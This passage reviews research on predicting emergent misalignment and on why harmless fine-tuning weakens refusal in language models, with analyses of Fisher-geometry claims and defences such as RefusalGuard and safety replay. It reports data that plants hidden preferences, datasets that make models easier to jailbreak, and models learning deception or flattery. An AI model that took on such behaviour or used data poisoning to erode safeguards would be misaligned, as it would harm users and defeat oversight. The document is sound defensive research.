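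Whether training data does harm may depend on its format rather than on who wrote it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted ones caused more. A model learns how to respond to a user from answers like these, while a story about a villain teaches it what villains do. Both kinds of text can have a high projection onto a persona vector.

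The effect of an example also depends on the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* ranked examples of bad career advice by their influence on misalignment, then retrained OLMo 3 7B without a fifth of them, using 12 combinations of starting values and data order. Removing the most influential fifth reduced misalignment from 45% to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the fifth that a harmfulness classifier rated worst made no significant difference. Influence scores calculated from one model worked less well on others.

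This is a reason to examine a model's internals as well as the data. But the influence scores came from the gradients of a model that was already misaligned, so developers can use them to explain the result but not to predict it before the first training run.

### Using the first gradient step

For each of 75 prompts unrelated to the training data, Nadaf took the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. He used gradients from the model before fine-tuning to calculate how much the first step of Adam would change this margin, then compared the result with the actual change during training. The correlation across prompts was between 0.77 and 0.80, and the relationship at step 20 was almost the same as at step 375.

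This forecast follows from the same first-order reasoning as the analysis of lazy training. It predicts which prompts will move, mostly because some prompts are easier to move than others, but it doesn't identify the dangerous dataset. The cosine between the first step and the gradient of the margin was 0.019 for insecure code, 0.023 for harmless chat, and 0.032 for insecure code whose link to the prompts had been destroyed.

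The comparison between insecure code and code presented as teaching material is cleaner, because the code is identical in both. The insecure version moved the margin more on 69% of the prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the average effect. Models trained on the teaching version gave at least as many misaligned answers as models trained on the insecure version.

Zhang and colleagues used another method to predict alignment scores on individual test questions. Their predictions, based on activations from before fine-tuning, explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between questions. Fitting the predictor required the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so the method could reduce testing but would still require the training run.

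Drake and Eberstadt measured how relevant the persona direction was to the loss on each of four datasets. Ranking the datasets by this measure matched their ranking by how much misalignment they caused. The result is promising but needs testing on more datasets, because a random ranking would be correct one time in 24. The test also covered only one family of models.

### Comparing the forecasts

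Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, skip gradients altogether. They average the original model's activations over the training data, multiply the average by a constant, add it to the activations on test questions and observe how the answers change. They tried this on harmless-looking data that give a model a hidden preference:

| Preference of Qwen3-14B | Before training | Forecast | After training |
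|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was close for pandas and the United Kingdom, much too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. The researchers also chose the constant between 0 and 8 that gave the best result, which a developer couldn't know before training the model. The method predicted unsafe answer rates of 45.1% for secure code and 44.9% for insecure code. The true rates were 47.9% and 45.4%, so there was little difference to detect in this experiment.

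Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) study preference training in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using feature strengths instead of angles. They find the SAE features that differ most between preferred and rejected answers and treat each as a hypothesis about what the model will learn. This helped them find that training on Dolci, a widely used preference dataset, made a model easier to jailbreak.

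The largest test of forecasting, which uses no geometry, is *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It contains over 5,000 questions about whether training one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets would significantly increase a particular bad behaviour, such as flattery or deception. In its best forecaster, a language model reads the training data and rates how coherently and broadly the data push towards bad behaviour. A simple formula then combines these ratings with how often the behaviour in question increased in earlier training runs and how often the model shows it before training.

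The forecaster was tested on new datasets and on stronger models than those it was fitted to. In 80% of comparisons between a case where the behaviour increased and one where it didn't, it gave the first a higher probability. Chance is 50%, and frontier models that were simply asked for a forecast scored between 48% and 65%. The breadth rating contributed most, which fits the idea that misalignment spreads more through a general persona than through similar topics.

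The benchmark measures behaviour with multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the ratings to remove examples from a real chat dataset, the retrained models usually did better on these questions, but an audit of longer conversations with GPT-4.1 showed no clear improvement.

The benchmark doesn't include persona vectors or the method of Wang and colleagues, because both need access to activations and many of the test models are proprietary. It is therefore still unknown whether geometry would improve on a language model's forecast from reading the data. A fair comparison would test the geometric methods and the language model's forecast on the same open models and datasets, and fix the layer, direction and any scaling constant before training.

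## Why can harmless fine-tuning weaken refusal?

Persona scores and similar filters screen training data for bad content. But fine-tuning on harmless data such as Alpaca can also make a model refuse less. This is puzzling if safety depends on only a few directions in weight space, because an update for an unrelated task should have almost no component along them.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) quantify the puzzle in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. If an update points in a random direction in the space of n weights, the expected share of its squared length in a fixed d-dimensional subspace is d/n. With a billion weights and a safety subspace of 1,000 dimensions, that share is one millionth. As evidence that the sensitive part of a model is small, they cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safety, while removing a random 3% had a negligible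 effect.

### A path that bends

Their answer is that the first update may well miss the safety subspace, but later ones don't. To describe the subspace, they use the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to its weights. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is about

½ΔᵀFΔ.

Springer and colleagues average F over the prompts that test a skill, such as refusing harmful requests. They assume that the original model already gives the ideal answers, so any divergence on these prompts counts as harm. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

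- F has a few large eigenvalues, and the rest are negligible. The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace.
- The fine-tuning gradient g is initially almost orthogonal to this subspace.
- As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the subspace. The strength of this turning, weighted by F, is at least γ.

The third condition concerns the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Under gradient flow, the weight change after time t is

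−tg + ½t²Hg + (terms of order t³),

where H contains the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. Even if g has no component in the sensitive subspace, Hg can have one.

Two weights are enough to see the effect. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x − cxy and the safety loss ½Ly², and start at the origin. The first gradient is (−1, 0), so training increases x and leaves y alone. But once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the fine-tuning loss. For small ct, x grows like t and y like ct²/2, so the safety loss is about

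Lc²t⁴/8.

With c = 0.2 and L = 100, the harm is about 0.5 at t = 1 and 8 at t = 2. Doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16.

A defence that removes the dangerous part of the first gradient does nothing here, because that part is zero. Removing the y component of the gradient at every step would work. In a real network, the sensitive directions can change during training, so a defence would have to keep re-estimating them.

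### Does the fourth-power law follow?

Springer and colleagues state that harm grows at least as fast as t⁴ whenever the three conditions hold, and call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable". Their proof doesn't establish this. It combines a lower bound on the harm from moving into the sensitive subspace with a lower bound on how far the weights move into it. The bound on harm subtracts an error of order ‖Δ‖³, where Δ is the whole weight change, not just its sensitive part. Since ‖Δ‖ grows like t, the proof subtracts a term of order t³ from one of order t⁴. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴, and the ratio grows as t shrinks. For short times, the bound can therefore be negative, in which case it doesn't show that any harm occurs.

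The appendices don't fix this problem. One lets the sensitive subspace rotate and another relaxes the assumption of ideal answers, but both keep the cubic error.

The conclusion can be false even when all three conditions hold. Suppose we change the safety loss in the example to ½L(y − cx²/2)². The Fisher matrix at the origin and the fine-tuning path stay the same, but the safe weights now lie on the curve y = cx²/2, which the path follows almost exactly. The harm is about 0.00005 at t = 1 and 0.01 at t = 2, instead of 0.5 and 8. To cause harm, the path has to bend away from the safe region, which may be curved too. The appendix on rotation adds a condition that the subspace must turn slowly compared with the path, so its proof would not cover this example.

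Two smaller problems remain. First, the stated law multiplies γ² by the smallest of F's large eigenvalues, but γ already includes F, and the proof produces no such factor. Second, if the initial overlap is small but not zero, its effect dominates at first, and the bending matters only later.

The first version of the example shows that the mechanism is still possible, but nobody has shown that it causes language models to lose refusal. Springer and colleagues didn't measure γ or check whether harm grows like t⁴. They cite a sharp drop in refusal within five steps of harmless fine-tuning. But a fourth-power effect starts more slowly than a first-order one, so an early drop doesn't favour their explanation.

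They think the second-order term requires too much computation, but Hg can be estimated without the full matrix H. A developer could compute the gradient, move the weights slightly along it, compute the gradient again, and divide the change in the gradient by the step size. This can be done before fine-tuning, so the coupling could plausibly be used to make a forecast.

### The overlap score

Springer and colleagues tested an "overlap score" instead of the coupling. The score is ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the weight change from fine-tuning. In the first version of the example, Δ is about (1, 0.1) at t = 1, so the score is 100 × 0.1² = 1, which is twice the harm.

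For real models, they treated each weight matrix separately and used random projection to compress its changes to 4,096 dimensions. They estimated F from 100 safe responses and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. This supports the first condition less than it appears to, because an estimate from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues for any model.

They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

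| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
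| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the score was clearly higher for bad advice and harmful answers than for the first three datasets. It didn't clearly separate those three from the 100 selected Alpaca examples, which earlier researchers had picked because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. These examples are the best test of the original puzzle because they look harmless, yet training on them raised LLaMA's harmfulness substantially, to 3.70. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the diversity of Alpaca may explain the exception.

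School mathematics is another difficult case. Fine-tuning on it raised Qwen's harmfulness score to 3.42, but Springer and colleagues report substantially lower overlap for the benign group that includes it.

With LoRA, the score wasn't clearly related to harmfulness. They suspect that intruder dimensions make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide. The LoRA results also contradict their claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, since LLaMA's harmfulness score didn't rise after training on summaries or mathematics.

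The score can be computed only after training, because its formula uses the weight change from the finished run, although Springer and colleagues describe it as requiring only the dataset and a precomputed F. The score also grows with the square of that change, so a dataset can score high just by moving the weights farther. One could turn the score into a forecast by using the weight change from the first few gradient steps instead, then testing whether the ranking of datasets stays the same.

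### Why updates are not random

The puzzle has a simpler explanation if fine-tuning gradients already point towards the sensitive directions at the first step. The spillover theorem describes one way this can happen. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which follows from deep networks' tendency to learn low-rank weights.

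Suppose a two-layer linear network computes w·(Wx) and has learned w = (1, 0) on an old task. Only the first row of W affects the output, so the old task is sensitive only to changes in that row, and a new task's gradient for W is zero outside it. Both tasks therefore depend on the same few weight directions, even if their data have nothing in common.

Peng and colleagues measured this by comparing the weight change from training on a new task with the directions in which the old task's loss curves most. Nearly 10% of the squared length of the change lay in the most curved 0.06% of directions, over 150 times the share expected by chance. This happened even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text.

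They also proved an approximate lower bound on the alignment at the first step of training for deep linear networks. On their scale, a random update has an alignment of 1. If the inputs have 100 dimensions and the old task uses five equally strong modes, the bound is 0.5 for one layer and 20 for two. The proof assumes an L2 penalty and new inputs that are random rotations of the old ones.

This uses implicit bias directly to explain a side effect. The low rank comes from the original training, so a developer could measure it before fine-tuning. But Peng and colleagues studied ordinary forgetting, and it is not yet known whether refusal depends on the same high-curvature directions.

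Ponkshe et al. (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether a separate safety subspace exists. In five Llama and Qwen models, weight subspaces that amplified safe behaviour also amplified useful behaviour, and prompts with different safety implications activated overlapping representations. If there is no separate safety subspace, we have no reason to expect the gradient for a useful task to avoid the directions that matter for safety.

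Curvature can still matter in this simpler account, but it is the curvature of the old loss rather than a bend in the path. If a model is at a minimum of its safety loss, the gradient of that loss is zero, so no other gradient can conflict with it. Yet a step of 0.1 along y in the example still causes harm of 0.5. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports such an effect in Pythia-70M. After fine-tuning the model, the researchers resumed training on pretraining data and split each change in the fine-tuning loss into a part from the gradient and a part from the curvature. The curvature part mattered more when the fine-tuning data had included less pretraining data. Narrow fine-tuning therefore seems to leave a model in a sharper minimum, which further training can disturb more easily. The experiment doesn't test whether the path bends towards the sensitive directions, as Springer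 and colleagues propose.

### Moving back towards earlier training

Another possibility is that harmless fine-tuning partly undoes the safety training. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that long early training creates dominant behaviour, and that alignment shifts the model only slightly away from it. Later fine-tuning would then pull the model back towards that behaviour.

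To test this, the researchers used the model's training history to define a "reversion direction" in activation space. During fine-tuning, the cosine between the shift in activations and this direction was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. Blocking movement along the direction reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of task performance. This reduction is stronger evidence than the cosines, which the researchers compared only with those of random directions. They don't claim the direction is the only one relevant to safety.

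The cosine of 0.43 suggests that the activations move in a harmful direction from the start. The initial orthogonality condition concerns weights, so this doesn't refute it, but it does make a first-order explanation more plausible. Since the direction depends on earlier training, researchers can specify it before fine-tuning.

However, fine-tuning doesn't seem to weaken refusal by simply reversing the weight changes that alignment made. Yang, Zhang and colleagues took the difference between the weights of an aligned and an unaligned model as the alignment direction. Changing the weights along this direction largely preserved safety, while orthogonal changes quickly damaged safety. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a similar result for behaviour built into the weights with a steering vector. Fine-tuning moved the weights along the steering direction 2.9 times as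 much as along random directions, but that movement was almost orthogonal to the change that would have undone the edit (average cosine 0.07). The behaviour could fade even though most of the edit was still in the weights.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) explains reversion through output probabilities. As in Labunets's formula, training lowers the probability of outputs that the model produces more often than they appear in the data. Huang and colleagues split this effect into a rebound force, which depends on the model's own probabilities, and a driving force, which depends on the data.

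In the simplest case, training on one prompt changes the logits only for that prompt, and aligned and misaligned answers never begin with the same token. If a is the probability of an aligned answer, the rebound force is

−a × (sum of squared shares of aligned openings) + (1 − a) × (sum of squared shares of misaligned openings).

Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time, and its other answers are spread evenly over ten openings. If every refusal begins with "I", the force is −0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the refusals are split equally among four openings, the force is only −0.22. Refusals that all begin the same way are therefore easier to undo, which fits Labunets's finding that models trained on more varied openings were somewhat more robust to tampering.

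Huang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning reversed earlier alignment, and that repeating the alignment training restored it faster than the first round had produced it. They saw this for safety, emergent misalignment and text sentiment. So the first round left traces in the model even after much of the aligned behaviour had gone.

The theory explains less about harmless data. A model rarely refuses harmless questions, so training on them does little to reduce refusal directly. Any effect on harmful requests must spread through the tangent kernel, and Huang and colleagues assume that its relative structure stays roughly stable. If the model already predicts the training answers perfectly, the two forces cancel and training changes nothing.

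### Does preserving the geometry preserve refusal?

If changes in geometry cause the loss of refusal, preventing them should protect it. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, froze a model's weights and trained small edits to its activations, with a penalty on the part of each edit that lies in the refusal subspace:

loss = task loss + λ‖P(h′ − h)‖².

Here h and h′ are the activations before and after the edit, and P projects onto the refusal subspace of the original model. If that subspace is the first coordinate, an edit of (0.3, 2) adds a penalty of only 0.09λ, so the model can still learn through the second coordinate.

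The main test of RefusalGuard used Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, trained on ten harmful examples. After LoRA training, about 70% of attacks succeeded. With RefusalGuard, at most 3% did, but accuracy on three benchmarks was 6 to 10 percentage points lower than with LoRA. RefusalGuard differs from LoRA in more than the penalty, so this comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect, although a separate analysis found that activation edits without the penalty also weakened refusal. The test shows that blocking changes in the refusal subspace can stop a model from learning to comply with harmful requests. It is less informative about harmless training, where the data doesn't teach compliance with such requests.

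Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in sequence (programming, German-language summaries and science questions). Averaged over all six task orders, the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

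The effect of a dataset depended on which datasets the model had already been fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning on science questions raised Llama's rate by 5 points when they came first, but by 13 and 22 points in the two orders where they came last. A forecast made for the original model may therefore be wrong once the model has been fine-tuned on other data.

They then mixed 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000 examples. Of the 500, 350 were harmful requests and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious. In one version, called supervised replay, the model trained on refusals of the harmful requests and helpful answers to the rest. In another, called distillation, it learned to match the original model's logits on the same examples. The results for Mistral, averaged over three orders, were:

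| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Cosine with original refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 1.000 |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 0.737 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 0.718 |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 0.976 |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 0.960 |

The refused harmless requests came from a test set of questions that resemble unsafe ones.

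Training on the tasks alone made the model less safe, while supervised replay made it refuse almost all harmful requests and about two thirds of the harmless ones in the test. Both turned the refusal direction by almost the same angle, so we can't tell from a large rotation whether refusal has become weaker or stronger.

A small rotation isn't a reliable sign that refusal is intact either. The refusal direction turned by 13 degrees with distillation alone and by 16 degrees with both methods, and its length stayed within 2% of the original in both cases. Yet the model trained with distillation alone answered 46.7% of harmful requests, while the model trained with both methods answered 7.1%. Predicting the direction's length and angle perfectly would not have predicted most of that difference.

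Distillation kept both the geometry and the behaviour close to the original model's, but the original Mistral already answered half of all harmful requests. Llama started out much safer, and it answered 4.9% of harmful requests after distillation, compared with 38.3% after training on the tasks alone.

Supervised replay may also have changed how Llama refuses. In the original model, removing the refusal direction from the activations eliminated 69% of refusals of harmful requests. After supervised replay, removing the new model's own refusal direction eliminated only 6%.
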